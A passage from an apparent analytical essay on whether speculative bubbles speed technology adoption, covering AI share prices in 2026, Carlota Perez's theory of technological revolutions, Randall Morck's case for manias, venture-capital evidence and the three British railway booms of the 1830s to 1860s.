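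Gutierrez and Ready reran the 2009 model with its original code and found that the fall in prices depends on an artificial assumption in the simple version, which is that the economy can adopt the technology only on a single date fixed in advance. Shortly before that date, one piece of good news can turn adoption from unlikely to nearly certain, and the sudden jump in economy-wide risk lowers prices. If the economy can instead adopt at the best time, each piece of good news only brings the expected date a little closer. The risk then builds up gradually, better profits outweigh it, and prices rise throughout. This result held for all 16 combinations of settings in their main comparison. In the more realistic version with flexible timing, they could produce a bubble only with settings they consider implausible.

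The 2009 explanation also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving. In the dot-com crash, however, the profitability of the most highly priced Nasdaq companies fell along with their share prices. Together, these two results are fairly strong evidence against the 2009 explanation of that crash. They don't count against the earlier argument about uncertain growth, because it doesn't require good news to push prices down.

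Gutierrez and Ready found that AI companies' share prices and profitability rose together until the end of 2025. Prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman treated the fall as a bubble bursting, but admitted he was less confident than he had been about the housing bubble 20 years earlier, because AI is so new. If AI companies' profits kept growing while their shares fell, that would fit the 2009 explanation and a deflating bubble equally well.

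Records of who bought the shares would help more in choosing between the two accounts. In Pástor and Veronesi's models, investors' experience makes no difference. A boom that appears only where novices can easily trade, as with Brush's lamps, therefore supports Goldfarb and Kirsch's account, since the uncertainty about electric lighting was much the same in Cleveland and London. Both accounts can be partly right, because uncertainty may justify some of a rise in prices and novices may then push prices further.

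Goldfarb and Kirsch note that the difference between a foolish bubble and a sensible bet that fails matters for policy, because governments have a reason to prevent only the first. It matters less for what a crash leaves behind, because a network remains whether its investors were foolish or sensible.

### How often building booms end in a bust

Evidence about price bubbles doesn't show how often overinvestment follows. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that needed physical construction (Warren and Gildea, 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*). Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle-making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

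There were 200 booms among nearly 800 technologies, so roughly three-quarters or more had no building boom. The median fall of 58% covers only the busts. If it holds for all the busts, about three in eight booms ended with a fall of 58% or more.

These figures come from Exponential View, a newsletter whose sister publication sells AI analysis to investment professionals. Warren and Gildea don't explain there how Gildea chose the technologies, or what counted as a boom or a bust. The choice could matter a lot, because histories mostly cover booms that burst. If the study missed 50 booms that levelled off without a bust, the true share of busts would be 60%. The share-price figure also can't cover projects that governments or private owners paid for.

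Greenwood and colleagues found that 53% of run-ups in American share prices ended in a crash, a lower rate than Gildea's. The two rates measure different things, but Gildea's would be higher if the sample leans towards famous failures, or if construction itself makes a bust more likely. The second explanation is plausible because a company can't easily undo a half-built network.

### AI's score in late 2026

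AI scores high on three of Goldfarb and Kirsch's factors and probably on the fourth as well. The two lighting cases are useful for comparison:

| Factor | Arc lighting, Cleveland, 1879 | Arc lighting, London, 1882 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who will profit | High | High | High |
| Pure-play shares open to the public | Almost none | Many | Several, now including Anthropic |
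| Shared story | Strong | Strong, with investment as part of it | Strong |
| Novice investors | Few | Probably many | Probably many, on indirect evidence |

The profits from AI could go to chipmakers, data-centre owners, model developers or companies that build products on those models. Competition could also pass most of the benefit to customers. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 were about double that, and the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter model the spending as a response to a possible productivity boom. But they choose the size of the boom to match the investment, so their model can't test whether the companies' hopes are realistic.

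Until recently AI scored lower on pure plays. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta pay for much of the construction, but their shares also depend on shopping, office software or advertising. The most sought-after AI companies were private, so small investors couldn't buy their shares, which the business blog Commoncog saw as an important difference from 1999. That changed on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest flotation on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Anthropic's fortunes depend almost wholly on AI, so its shares are a strict pure play. The flotation came too late to have caused the boom, and investors who wanted to bet on AI had already been buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia for years.

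*Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes one piece of evidence for a shared story, a study by economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School. They used a language model to score 170 years of articles in The Economist for signs of speculation. From these scores they estimated a 97% probability of an AI bubble in September 2026, compared with 94% for the period before the dot-com crash. The 97% is the top of a range of estimates, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). The economists also found that financial journalists constantly warn of bubbles that never come. Moreover, Goldfarb and Kirsch are concerned with stories that persuade people to buy, and an article warning of a bubble presumably discourages buying.

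The presence of novice investors is the hardest factor to score. Chatbots have made AI familiar to people who have never valued a company, and Goldfarb and Kirsch found that speculation is more likely when ordinary people can understand and use the product. An influx of novices is therefore likely, but brokers' records of who bought AI shares and when would be much better evidence.

The four factors also leave out whether customers are paying. Warren and Gildea think AI resembles past busts because it has pure-play shares and relies on outside money, much of it debt, but differs because its builders have not yet built more than customers are paying for. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Jared Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble" and also expects it to raise productivity significantly.

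A high score does not show when a crash will happen. Asked in February 2019 whether any other bubbles were forming, Goldfarb said, "Certainly in machine learning" (*Exploring Bubble Trouble*, Maryland Today). The example was self-driving cars, which had attracted huge investment but struggled in bad weather. Nvidia's roughly eightfold rise began almost four years later.

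## The argument that bubbles pay for what ordinary finance would not

A boom can bring a technology into use sooner only if it pays for something that ordinary lenders and companies would have refused or postponed. Economists have offered two main reasons why lenders and companies might hold back. Carlota Perez argues that established companies and institutions resist a new technology until speculators force it through. Randall Morck, a finance professor at the University of Alberta, argues that most of the value of an invention goes to people who didn't pay for it, so careful investors fund too few inventions and a mania makes up some of the shortfall. Morck's argument is easier to test and has more supporting evidence, but very little of that evidence measures whether bubbles do more good than harm.

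### Perez's sequence

Perez counts five technological revolutions since 1771. Each is a cluster of related technologies, usually with a cheap new input (such as steel or microchips) and a new infrastructure. Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, gives these dates, from which the last column follows:

| Revolution | Start | Bubble | Crash and recession | Golden age | Years from start to crash |
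|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and canals | 1771 | Canal mania | 1793–97 | "Great British leap" | 22 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom | 19 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | London-funded building in Argentina, Australia and the US | 1890–95 | Belle Époque | 15 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | Roaring Twenties | 1929–33 (Europe), 1929–43 (US) | Post-war boom | 21 |
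| Information and communications technology (ICT) | 1971 | Emerging markets, dot-coms, finance | 2007–? | None yet | 36 |

Finance leads the installation period, which covers the first two or three decades of a revolution and consists of *irruption* and *frenzy*. A crash and recession follow, called the *turning point*. Companies that make things then lead the deployment period, which consists of *synergy* and *maturity*.

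Irruption begins when the previous technological revolution has little room left to grow. By the early 1970s mass production had saturated its markets, so investors looked for better returns abroad and among the new electronics entrepreneurs. Most existing companies resist a new technology because it makes their skills and habits obsolete. Perez thinks the technology therefore needs speculative money and a state that doesn't intervene if it is to spread at all.

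Early successes then attract more money than the technology can use. *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (Roehner, 2003), a review of Perez's 2002 book of the same name, describes the frenzy as a decoupling of capital from technological capabilities. Incomes also become more unequal. The top tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, compared with about a third in the 1950s and 1960s.

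The frenzy ends because share prices can't outpace real values indefinitely. Perez writes in her 2002 book, as quoted by Stratechery, that recession brings "financial capital back to reality", while public anger creates the conditions for new institutions. If governments use the opportunity, a period of synergy follows, in which the technology modernises old industries as well as new ones. At maturity, progress levels off, profits shrink and investors begin looking for the next revolution.

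Popular versions of Perez's argument often leave out the role of governments. She argues that the crash only creates an opportunity, and that "free markets alone cannot do it." She considers financial regulation and public spending necessary but not sufficient, and wants an industrial policy that gives innovation a direction. Her example of a botched turning point is the 1930s, when she thinks resistance to the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of reform and public works, helped prolong the stagnation. In her view, Americans accepted the necessary institutions only after government and industry had worked together during the Second World War. A technology does not determine which institutions a country gets, since mass production served Western democracies, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

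### Where Perez places AI

Perez (2024) argues in *What Is AI's Place in History?* that AI is part of the ICT revolution, not a new technological revolution, because it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors. She compares it to plastics, which replaced natural materials in almost every industry and ruined several countries that exported those materials, but arrived midway through the age of mass production and spread as part of that revolution. Electricity had a similar place in the age of steel, since generators and long-distance cables needed cheap steel. AI may be a third leap for ICT, after the microprocessor and the internet.

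The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) uses Perez's history to put spending on data centres in perspective. But a golden age "of AI" doesn't follow from her 2024 essay. If AI is part of the ICT revolution, a crash in AI shares would not be the turning point of a new one. At most, it could renew political pressure for reforms that Perez thinks have been due since 2008. She also warns that AI is unlikely to move the economy in a better direction while financial markets remain unregulated and detached from production.

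Perez's classification of AI may turn out to be wrong by her own criteria. Cheap steel appeared midway through the railway age and became the basis of the next revolution, and early computers did the same during the age of mass production. Perez allows that AI, combined with biotechnology and new materials, could be at the centre of a sixth revolution. It is hard to see how anyone in 2026 could tell whether AI will be the basis of a new revolution, as steel was, or a development within the current one, as plastics were in the age of mass production.

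### Five cases and a movable date

Roehner admired Perez's book but pointed out that five cases are very few. A theory with more than five adjustable parts can fit five cases whether or not it is true. Most of the book's evidence is also descriptive, and Perez called the results tentative. Roehner suggested enlarging the sample by adding revolutions within single industries, such as nylon or jet airliners. The number five is itself debatable. In *Technological Revolutions*, Perez and Murray Leach (2022) survey existing studies to settle which revolutions to count.

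Dating the phases is more difficult. In 2003 Roehner, applying Perez's terms, wrote that the economy was already in the synergy phase, but in 2012 Perez put it at the turning point. A 2022 post listed in Perez's *Articles and Blogs* gives six reasons why the installation period of ICT has lasted so long, chiefly China and a global financial system cut off from the real economy. In 2024 Perez wrote that the world was on the threshold of a golden age. Ben Thompson dates the start of deployment to the dot-com crash, and Wladawsky-Berger (2022) notes that Thompson and Perez disagree about this transition.

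In an interview with strategy+business, Perez said that each revolution lasted 45 to 60 years. By 2026 the ICT revolution had lasted 55 years, so on that schedule it should be nearly over, yet by her account its golden age hasn't started. She gave her reasons for the delay after it had happened, though they may well be right.

She also picks the crashes in hindsight. British railway shares crashed in 1837, in the late 1840s and in 1866, but only the late 1840s crash is a turning point in her scheme. The American railroad crash of 1873 isn't one either. Even with her theory, an investor in 1837 could not have told whether a golden age was two years away or thirteen.

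Perez names no outcome that would refute the theory. She can count prosperity after a crash as confirmation, and attribute its absence to governments failing to build the right institutions. To make the theory testable, she would have to specify in advance which crash is the turning point, what governments have to do, and how much productivity should then grow within, say, ten years. And because all five revolutions had a bubble, we can't tell from them how fast any would have spread without one. The theory makes the fifth step plausible but provides very little evidence for it.

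### Morck's case for manias

According to the studies collected in *Kindleberger Cycles* (Morck, 2021), corporate research earns the company that pays for it about 10 to 15% a year, but earns the economy as a whole well over 40%. The difference is the spillover to customers, imitators and later inventors. Research is chronically underfunded because a company compares only its own return with its cost of capital. If capital costs 10%, the company will reject a project that would earn it 5% and the whole economy 45%.

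Economists usually recommend patents or subsidies to close this gap, but Morck finds both disappointing. Patents raise the inventor's share, but they also block people who want to build on the invention. For example, a $612.5 million lawsuit over a "wireless e-mail" patent crippled BlackBerry, an early smartphone maker. Officials who award subsidies have trouble picking winners, and researchers who reviewed the evidence on subsidies found it inconclusive.

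During a mania, investors stop calculating expected returns, so projects that ordinary finance rejects can get funded. Investors couldn't calculate the return on a real innovation anyway, since nobody knows the prices, costs and probabilities involved. Instead, they copy people who seem to be doing well. The copying raises share prices, which looks like further success and attracts more copying. Young research companies benefit most, because they have no collateral to borrow against and have to sell shares. Shareholders lose money, but the inventions remain available after the crash. Morck names this pattern of mania, panic and crash after the economic historian Charles Kindleberger.

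Morck also argues that a mania can start a network. The first telephone is useless until other people have one, so a careful investor waits for others to go first. Hobart and Huber make a similar argument about coordination. Theirs requires only that two investments would each fail alone but succeed together, so it can hold even when there is no general shortage of research money. Sometimes, though, a single company can make both investments itself without a bubble.

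The economist and investor William Janeway is more tolerant of borrowing than other defenders of bubbles. According to Morck, Janeway thinks credit can enlarge a technology bubble and even encourage innovation by raising demand across the economy. Morck would rather have regulators restrict credit during a mania so that the crash stays within the stock market.

Morck's boldest claim is that countries that tolerate manias grow faster than countries that suppress them. France restrained its stock market for longer than Britain did after the crash of 1720, and had only 750 miles of telegraph wire by 1852. This is weak evidence because Britain and France differed in many other ways. Causation could also run the other way, since a growing economy has more companies with shares worth buying.

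### From the average project to the last one

William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 3.7% of the value of their ideas. If this applies to the projects that bubbles fund, it makes a strong case for bubbles. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 60, so its investors lose 40. If the 60 is 3.7% of the total value, that total is about 1,620 and society gains about 1,520 after costs. Society would break even if other people gained just 40, which means investors could keep as much as 60% of the value.

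Part of that gain may have come without the boom. If someone would have built the same project five years later anyway, the boom only brought the gain forward by five years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, having a net gain of 1,520 now instead of in five years is worth about 330. That is still far more than the investors lost, but less than a quarter of the original figure.

A more serious problem is that 3.7% is an average across innovations, whereas a boom adds projects at the margin. Ideas spill over because other people can copy them, and a company that builds a third railway line beside two others adds no new idea. The following figures are invented:

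| Line on the same route | Cost | Value added for society | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Second | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Third | 100 | 25 | −75 |
| All three | 300 | 445 | 145 |

Suppose the third line also returns 60 to its investors, but 50 of that comes from passengers who would otherwise have used the first two lines, so only 10 is new. If shorter walks to the station are worth another 15, society gets 25 for the 100 invested. The investors' accounts look the same as those of the project that was worth 1,620, but here their 60 overstates the value to society because most of it came from other railways.

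Together, the three lines produce 445 of value for a cost of 300, but the net gain would have been 75 higher if building had stopped at two. Someone who judges the boom by its total will conclude that it paid and miss the loss on the third line. British promoters did build duplicate lines in practice.

The estimates Morck reports for American research show some of the same decline. The social return rose in the early 1990s, fell from the middle of the decade as investment surged, and stabilised after the crash of 2000. The money added during the boom therefore probably funded less valuable research. But the average return stayed between roughly 60 and 80% a year, far above any plausible cost of capital, so even the weaker projects may have been worth funding. The estimates cover only research, so the result may not hold for track, cable or buildings.

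Morck also argues that subsidised research may draw talent away from better projects at new companies. Companies funded during a mania hire from the same pool of engineers. If this takes engineers away from useful work elsewhere, the value of that work is a further loss, which the calculation for a single project omits.

### Start-ups funded in hot markets

*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) provides the best direct evidence that booms change what investors fund. The study covers 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and tracks their outcomes up to the end of 2010. It measures how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups that got their first funding in the same quarter.

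Start-ups first funded in hot quarters failed more often. About 35% of those funded in a quarter busier than 75% of the others went bankrupt, compared with 20% for a quarter busier than only 25% of them. But start-ups from the hot quarter that later went public were worth about $54 million more on the day they floated, compared with a median value of $151 million. They also filed more patents in the three years after their first funding, and other inventors cited those patents more. The combination of more failures and bigger successes suggests that investors were making riskier bets, because if they had simply become careless, the successes should have been smaller too.

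New technologies might both attract money and be risky, in which case the money wouldn't be causing the risk-taking. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments tend to invest in buyouts and venture capital together, so a good period for buyout funds brings venture capitalists extra cash for reasons unrelated to new inventions. The effect of this extra cash on risk-taking was larger than in the simple comparison. The check works only if buyout fundraising doesn't predict riskier inventions two years later for some other reason, which seems reasonable but can't be proved.

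The same investors also changed their behaviour as the market heated up, so newcomers can't explain the whole result. Experienced investors had bigger successes in hot markets. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found no clear sign that less experienced investors had bigger successes to make up for the failures.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain in a theoretical paper why plentiful money encourages novelty. In a made-up example, an experiment costs 10 and has a one-in-five chance of working. If it works, another 50 builds a product worth 150. If it fails, the investor stops and loses only the first 10, so the average gain is 10. If a successful experiment has only an even chance of attracting the next 50, the average gain falls to zero. Raising all 60 at the start removes that risk, but if the company then spends it all even when the experiment fails, the average result is a loss of 30. A hot market makes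 the second round of money more likely, which matters most for ideas that will probably fail their first test.

By the same reasoning, a crash should push investors towards safer companies. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews research on how booms and busts affect which start-ups get money, regardless of the opportunities available. These findings support the idea that booms help new technologies, but not the idea that crashes do.

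### More innovation and net benefit

Research on patents and listed companies also supports the argument. Morck cites the economists Martin and Ventura, who found that corporate investment rises sharply during stock-market bubbles, and Valentin Haddad, Paul Ho and Erik Loualiche, who found that this is especially true of companies with more important patents. He also cites Tom Nicholas, among others, for the finding that innovations financed during the bubbles of the 1920s and 1990s were unusually important. Morck does not give the size of these effects. Important inventions may also have caused the bubbles, since investors had good reason to be excited about radio and electricity in the 1920s. The buyout-fund check addresses this problem for start-ups, but the importance of 1920s inventions does not by itself show that the bubble made them possible.

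None of these results measures net benefit. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf counted patents only for start-ups that went public, which leaves out the failures, and their $54 million figure also applies only to companies that went public. In another sample they cite, 13% of start-ups did. If 13 in 100 go public in a quiet market at an average of $300 million each, they are worth $3.9 billion together. In a hot market, at $354 million each, 11 would be worth about the same, so two fewer flotations per 100 start-ups would cancel out the gain. This is a rough illustration that ignores takeovers and spillovers, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf did find that start-ups funded in quiet markets were more likely to go public. A hot market also funds more start-ups, so it can still produce more innovation in total, at a greater total cost.

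Morck admits that economists have rarely compared the social gains from bubbles with the losses. Kevin Lansing did so in a 2012 model that includes costly crashes. In it, a technology bubble benefits society if the social return on the technology is more than 2.5 times the private return. With private returns of 10 to 15%, the social return has to exceed 25 to 37.5%. Morck's figure of over 40% is only slightly above the upper end of that range, while his estimates of 60 to 80% are well above it. But these are averages, and returns differ widely between industries. Morck also cites a study that found large spillovers from research in pharmaceuticals and computers, but little or none in general machinery and equipment, where a bubble would fail Lansing's test.

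## Three British railway booms, their losses and the network they left

Britain had three railway booms between the 1830s and the 1860s, and each ended in a crash. The country and the technology were much the same each time, but the results differed. Shareholders who held on through the first boom earned good returns. The second ruined many shareholders, and the third was a disaster for investors and may not have been worthwhile for the public either. Trains kept running after all three crashes, so track can survive a crash whether or not the boom that financed it was worthwhile.

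Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, has done much of the research on the finances of these booms. Most of the figures below are his.

| | 1830s | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of railway | 208 (1833) to 2,044 (1843) | 2,240 (1844) to 6,890 (1851) | 10,433 (1860) to 15,537 (1870) |
| Money invested | £70–75 million | About twice as much | About as much as in the 1840s, in a much larger economy |
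| Main funding | Ordinary shares, some loans | Ordinary shares, with more loans and preference shares later | Loans, preference shares and contractors' IOUs |
| Ordinary shareholders | Years of paper losses, then good dividends | Heavy, lasting losses | Heavy losses, partly hidden inside large companies |

### The boom that paid off

Engineers developed the steam railway to haul coal slowly over short distances. A 30-mile line that opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830 showed that people would also pay to travel fast, and promoters assumed the same would be true across the country. Share prices soared in 1835 and 1836 and soon collapsed. By the end of 1843 the Great Western and the London and Southampton railways were both very profitable, although the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill had written in 1836 that it seemed absurd to expect both to be.

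How companies raised money helps explain why they finished the lines. An investor typically bought a £50 share with a deposit of £2, and the company demanded the rest in instalments, known as calls, as it built. Anyone who stopped paying could lose the shares or face a lawsuit. A short burst of enthusiasm therefore committed shareholders to years of payments. Railway spending peaked in 1838 and 1839, at about 2% of national income a year, when share prices had already crashed and the Bank of England was close to shutting its doors.

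*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) follows one shareholder in the London and Southampton Railway, later renamed the London and South Western. By June 1835 the shareholder had paid in £10 for a holding with a market value of £5.50. By the end of 1843, after paying every call and taking up every offer of new shares, the shareholder had put in £95.50 and owned shares worth £172. In late 1844 those shares paid dividends at a rate of 9.7% a year on the money invested, when government bonds paid 3%.

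Most lines did less well. Dividends across 52 established railways were 4.3% in early 1843 and rose to 7.3% by July 1847, whereas promoters had promised 10 to 15%. Investors also gained only if they could wait or had bought during the slump. In January 1840, shareholders in a big group of companies, excluding the three best large lines, had paid in £18.0 million for shares worth £14.9 million.

Later earnings justified the prices of 1836, so the episode was a boom and bust but arguably not a bubble. It is also good evidence that a boom can cause construction. The crash contributed nothing to the building, which continued because investors had to keep paying calls on their shares after they had lost their enthusiasm.

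### The mania of the 1840s

In 1843 Parliament authorised only 91 miles of new railway, and The Economist thought that most of the great English lines already existed. But harvests were good, interest rates were falling and the lines of the 1830s had begun to pay. Parliament authorised 805 miles in 1844 and 2,700 in 1845. (Companies needed its approval because only Parliament could force landowners to sell.)

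An index of railway share prices peaked at 167.9 in July 1845, and the market crashed that October. Promoters still submitted about 800 schemes by the deadline at the end of November, and in 1846 Parliament authorised a record 4,538 miles. It authorised 1,354 miles in 1847, 371 in 1848 and just 8 in 1850. Companies left about half of this mileage unbuilt.

Construction lagged behind these approvals. According to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), railway investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the whole national budget was about £50 million. The share index reached its low of 60.5 in October 1849, 64% below the peak. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares, originally priced at £50, that had risen to £120 and were by then worth £20.

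Dividends kept rising for two years after share prices began to fall, because most of the new lines hadn't opened yet. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, found that dividends peaked at 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 and fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850. They stayed well below that peak for the following 20 years.

### Why building went on after prices fell

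As in the 1830s, shareholders still owed instalments on shares they had already bought. Many also had a good reason to finish the lines, since a half-built railway earns nothing. Suppose a line costs £100 and will earn £3 a year, and the company has already spent £50. The whole project returns only 3%, but spending the remaining £50 brings in the full £3 a year, a return of 6%, so it makes sense to continue. By 1850 this was much of the reason spending continued, though nobody was enthusiastic about it any more.

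Investors also drew the wrong lesson from the previous boom. Railway shares had slumped in the late 1830s too, and people who held on to them were glad they did. Many shareholders now blamed low prices on the calls and expected prices to recover once construction stopped.

Established companies also built lines because they feared their rivals. In 1843 the London and South Western had a monopoly on the route from London to Southampton. By 1850 a passenger could travel most of the way on the Great Western and use the London and South Western for only the last 32 miles, on a journey eight miles longer. Campbell and Turner digitised the railway timetables and removed one stretch of line at a time to see whether passengers could still complete their journeys by train. They found that 67% of the stretches had no alternative route in 1843, compared with only 18% of the same stretches by 1850.

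Campbell and Turner compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Shareholders as a group would have been better off if no company had expanded, but a company that didn't build while others did would have lost traffic. They also found that companies with bigger networks earned higher returns in 1850, though they had full profit figures for only 17 companies. If they are right, sensible managers could have produced much of the overbuilding, though they would still have needed investors willing to pay for it.

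### Forecasts that nobody added up

In the 1830s, companies sent out "traffic takers" to count the traffic already using the roads and canals along a route, and used the counts to estimate what a railway would earn. For six large railways, the 1836 estimates of yearly revenue totalled £1.05 million, and the lines earned £0.84 million in 1843. Odlyzko thinks that by 1845 such estimates were within 5 to 10% of actual revenue, which is more accurate than most forecasts for big transport projects today. The accuracy was partly luck, because the method relied on several false assumptions whose errors cancelled out.

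Investors in the 1840s wrongly believed that traffic on the lines of the 1830s had far exceeded the forecasts, an error they could have found with simple arithmetic. Those lines had promised profits of 10% or more but cost twice as much as planned, and around 1845 they paid about 5%. A 5% profit on £200 is £10, the same as a 10% profit on £100, so profits had roughly matched the forecasts. There was no surplus of traffic to rescue a weak project.

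The official forecasts of about 7% profit on the new lines were far too optimistic, although many investors dismissed them as too cautious. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40% lower, and running costs took about 50% of revenue instead of 40%. The table shows how these errors combine for a line planned to cost £100, assuming that revenue fell short by 35%.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
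|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £100 | £150 |
| Yearly revenue | £11.67 | £7.58 |
| Yearly running costs | £4.67 | £3.79 |
| Left for investors | £7.00 | £3.79 |
| Return | 7.0% | 2.5% |

The old method failed partly because it treated each railway separately, while Parliament was approving several for the same traffic. Competition also pushed down fares. During the 1840s passenger numbers rose by 180%, but passenger revenue rose by only 109%.

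A sounder forecast was possible for the industry as a whole. British railways earned about £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko calculates that investors' plans implied about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852, which was over a tenth of national income and as much as the entire tax burden. The railways actually earned £15 million in 1852. In October 1846, the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a widely read survey with the figures needed to see the problem, but by then Parliament had approved more than four-fifths of the mileage it authorised between 1844 and 1848. Most other critics worried about whether Britain could find the money to build the railways, and hardly mentioned whether enough people would use them.

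Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, judges investors less harshly. He finds that they predicted short-term changes in dividends well and, once short-term growth is taken into account, priced railway shares consistently with other shares throughout. This is compatible with Odlyzko's evidence, which concerns revenue several years ahead. Investors may have valued the next few dividends correctly but never worked out what the industry would have to earn in 1852. They could have made that costly mistake without being irrational.

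### George Hudson's frauds

Many accounts blame the collapse on George Hudson, the "Railway King", whose empire included four of Britain's largest railway companies. According to Harford, he paid dividends out of newly raised capital and had companies he controlled buy his own shares at inflated prices. Shareholders learned of the frauds in early 1849.

By then railway shares had been falling for more than three years. Odlyzko (2012) argues in *The Railway Mania* that fraud disguised the poor returns for a while but did not cause them. Average revenue per mile across the industry fell from £3,470 in 1845 to £2,080 in 1850. Corruption doesn't explain the high building costs either, because they stayed at about £35,000 a mile after the collapse, when shareholders were watching closely and companies had begun to employ professional accountants as auditors.

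The East Anglian Railway is an extreme example of a line that cost more and earned less than its promoters expected. They had forecast a construction cost of £8,786 a mile and annual earnings of £1,070 a mile. The line cost £18,342 a mile to build, and in 1855, after several years of service, it earned £687 a mile. Even with no running costs, that would have been a return of under 4%.

Hudson's false accounts may have persuaded some shareholders to keep paying calls on their shares. But honest accounts would still have shown that the trains were half-empty, and probably sooner.

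### The boom that hid its debts

After the 1840s, towns still wanted railways, but few people wanted ordinary railway shares, which paid an average dividend of 1.83% in 1850. Investors preferred railway bonds and preference shares, whose holders were paid before ordinary shareholders, but Parliament limited how much railways could borrow.

Odlyzko (2024), in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, explains how promoters got round the limit. They mainly used the "Lloyd's bond", named after the lawyer who invented it. It was a railway's certified promise to pay for particular goods or work, so it didn't legally count as a cash loan. The contractor could pledge it to a bank or finance company for cash and start building. Ordinary investors could not easily see how much a company owed. Nobody knows the total value of these bonds, but estimates go up to £30 million.

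In May 1866 the London finance house Overend, Gurney failed, and railway shares fell sharply. They fell again in 1867, when shareholders discovered the state of the companies' accounts. The London, Brighton and South Coast Railway had doubled its capital to £16 million in ten years while its revenue rose by only half, and its directors had kept up the dividend by counting repairs as new construction. Samuel Laing, the chairman who took over, said the £4 million spent on extensions had left shareholders worse off than if they had burned the money.

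Laing exaggerated, because many of the extensions did earn something. The industry's return on all capital fell only from 4.37% in 1865 to 4.01% in 1867, and reached 4.83% in 1872. Large companies absorbed many of the losses, and a growing economy brought them more traffic. Odlyzko told Harford it is debatable whether the gains to society in the 1860s outweighed what investors lost.

The three booms suggest that investors don't simply learn from a crash. The success of the 1830s helped cause the losses of the 1840s. Those losses made people wary of ordinary shares, so promoters sold them risky investments that looked like safe loans.

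### Why the track stayed in use

An asset can survive its owner's ruin if using it brings in more than it costs to run. Whoever owns it after the crash doesn't have to earn back what the builder spent. More exactly, it is worth keeping an asset in use as long as

$$R - C > rS$$

Here $R$ is yearly revenue, and $C$ is the yearly cost of running the asset, including repairs and replacing worn-out parts. $S$ is what the owner could sell the asset for, as scrap or for another use, and $r$ is the interest rate that money would earn. The original investors do well only if $R - C$ is at least $rK$, where $K$ is what the asset cost to build. A tunnel or an embankment is expensive to build and has almost no other use, so $K$ is far larger than $S$. As a result, the investors can lose money over a wide range of revenue while the trains keep running.

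British railways after the mania were well inside this range. In 1850 they took in £2,080 a mile, and running costs used up roughly half of that. Each mile had cost £35,200, so investors earned about 3%, roughly what government bonds paid. But the average railway could have lost nearly half its revenue, with the same running costs, before closing it would have saved money.

The Carmarthen and Cardigan, a 20-mile line in Wales, never became solvent, yet it kept operating independently until 1882. In one half-year around 1870 it took in £7,605 and spent £5,585 on running the railway. The remaining £2,020 was equivalent to a return of about 0.5% a year on its £765,842 of capital and debt.

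The law helped too. Courts decided that a railway's creditors could not seize its track and could claim only the money left after running costs. Parliament had let railways take people's land on the understanding that they would serve the public, and it did not want lenders to break them up. In the formula, this kept $S$ close to zero.

An owner can also put off repairs, so an asset may keep running for some years after it stops meeting the condition, though for less time if its parts wear out quickly. Meeting the condition also doesn't mean that customers get a bargain. In 1866 the Great Southern and Western bought the Irish line between Cork and Youghal for £310,000, a third of its nominal cost of £926,000. But Odlyzko thinks the line should have cost about that much in the first place, so most of the apparent discount was money that had never gone into the railway.

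### Would planners have done better?

The network's survival doesn't show what Britain would have had without the booms. Mark Casson, an economist at the University of Reading, tried to find out by designing a better network. Britain had about 20,000 miles of railway by 1914, and Casson's design provides an equivalent service with 13,000. It would have cost about 25% less to build, a saving worth some 15% of a year's national income then. *Campus author* (2009), the University of Reading's announcement of Casson's book, describes his design as the most efficient network possible with the knowledge of the time.

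Casson thinks a modest change of policy in 1845 would have avoided most of the waste. A government Railway Board had been reviewing schemes with a national network in mind, but Parliament ignored about a third of its advice and the government disbanded it that July.

Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts the design but doubts that planners in the 1840s would have produced it. Almost everyone then thought railways existed to connect big cities by lines as straight as possible, and the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, praised these "direct lines". But most passengers made short journeys. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway expected an average trip of 31 miles, but the actual average in 1843 was 14. Planners also assumed that traffic on a new line would level off after a year or two, but it kept growing for decades. Casson's design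 relies on traffic patterns from 1914 and on a method for estimating traffic between towns that planners in 1845 did not have.

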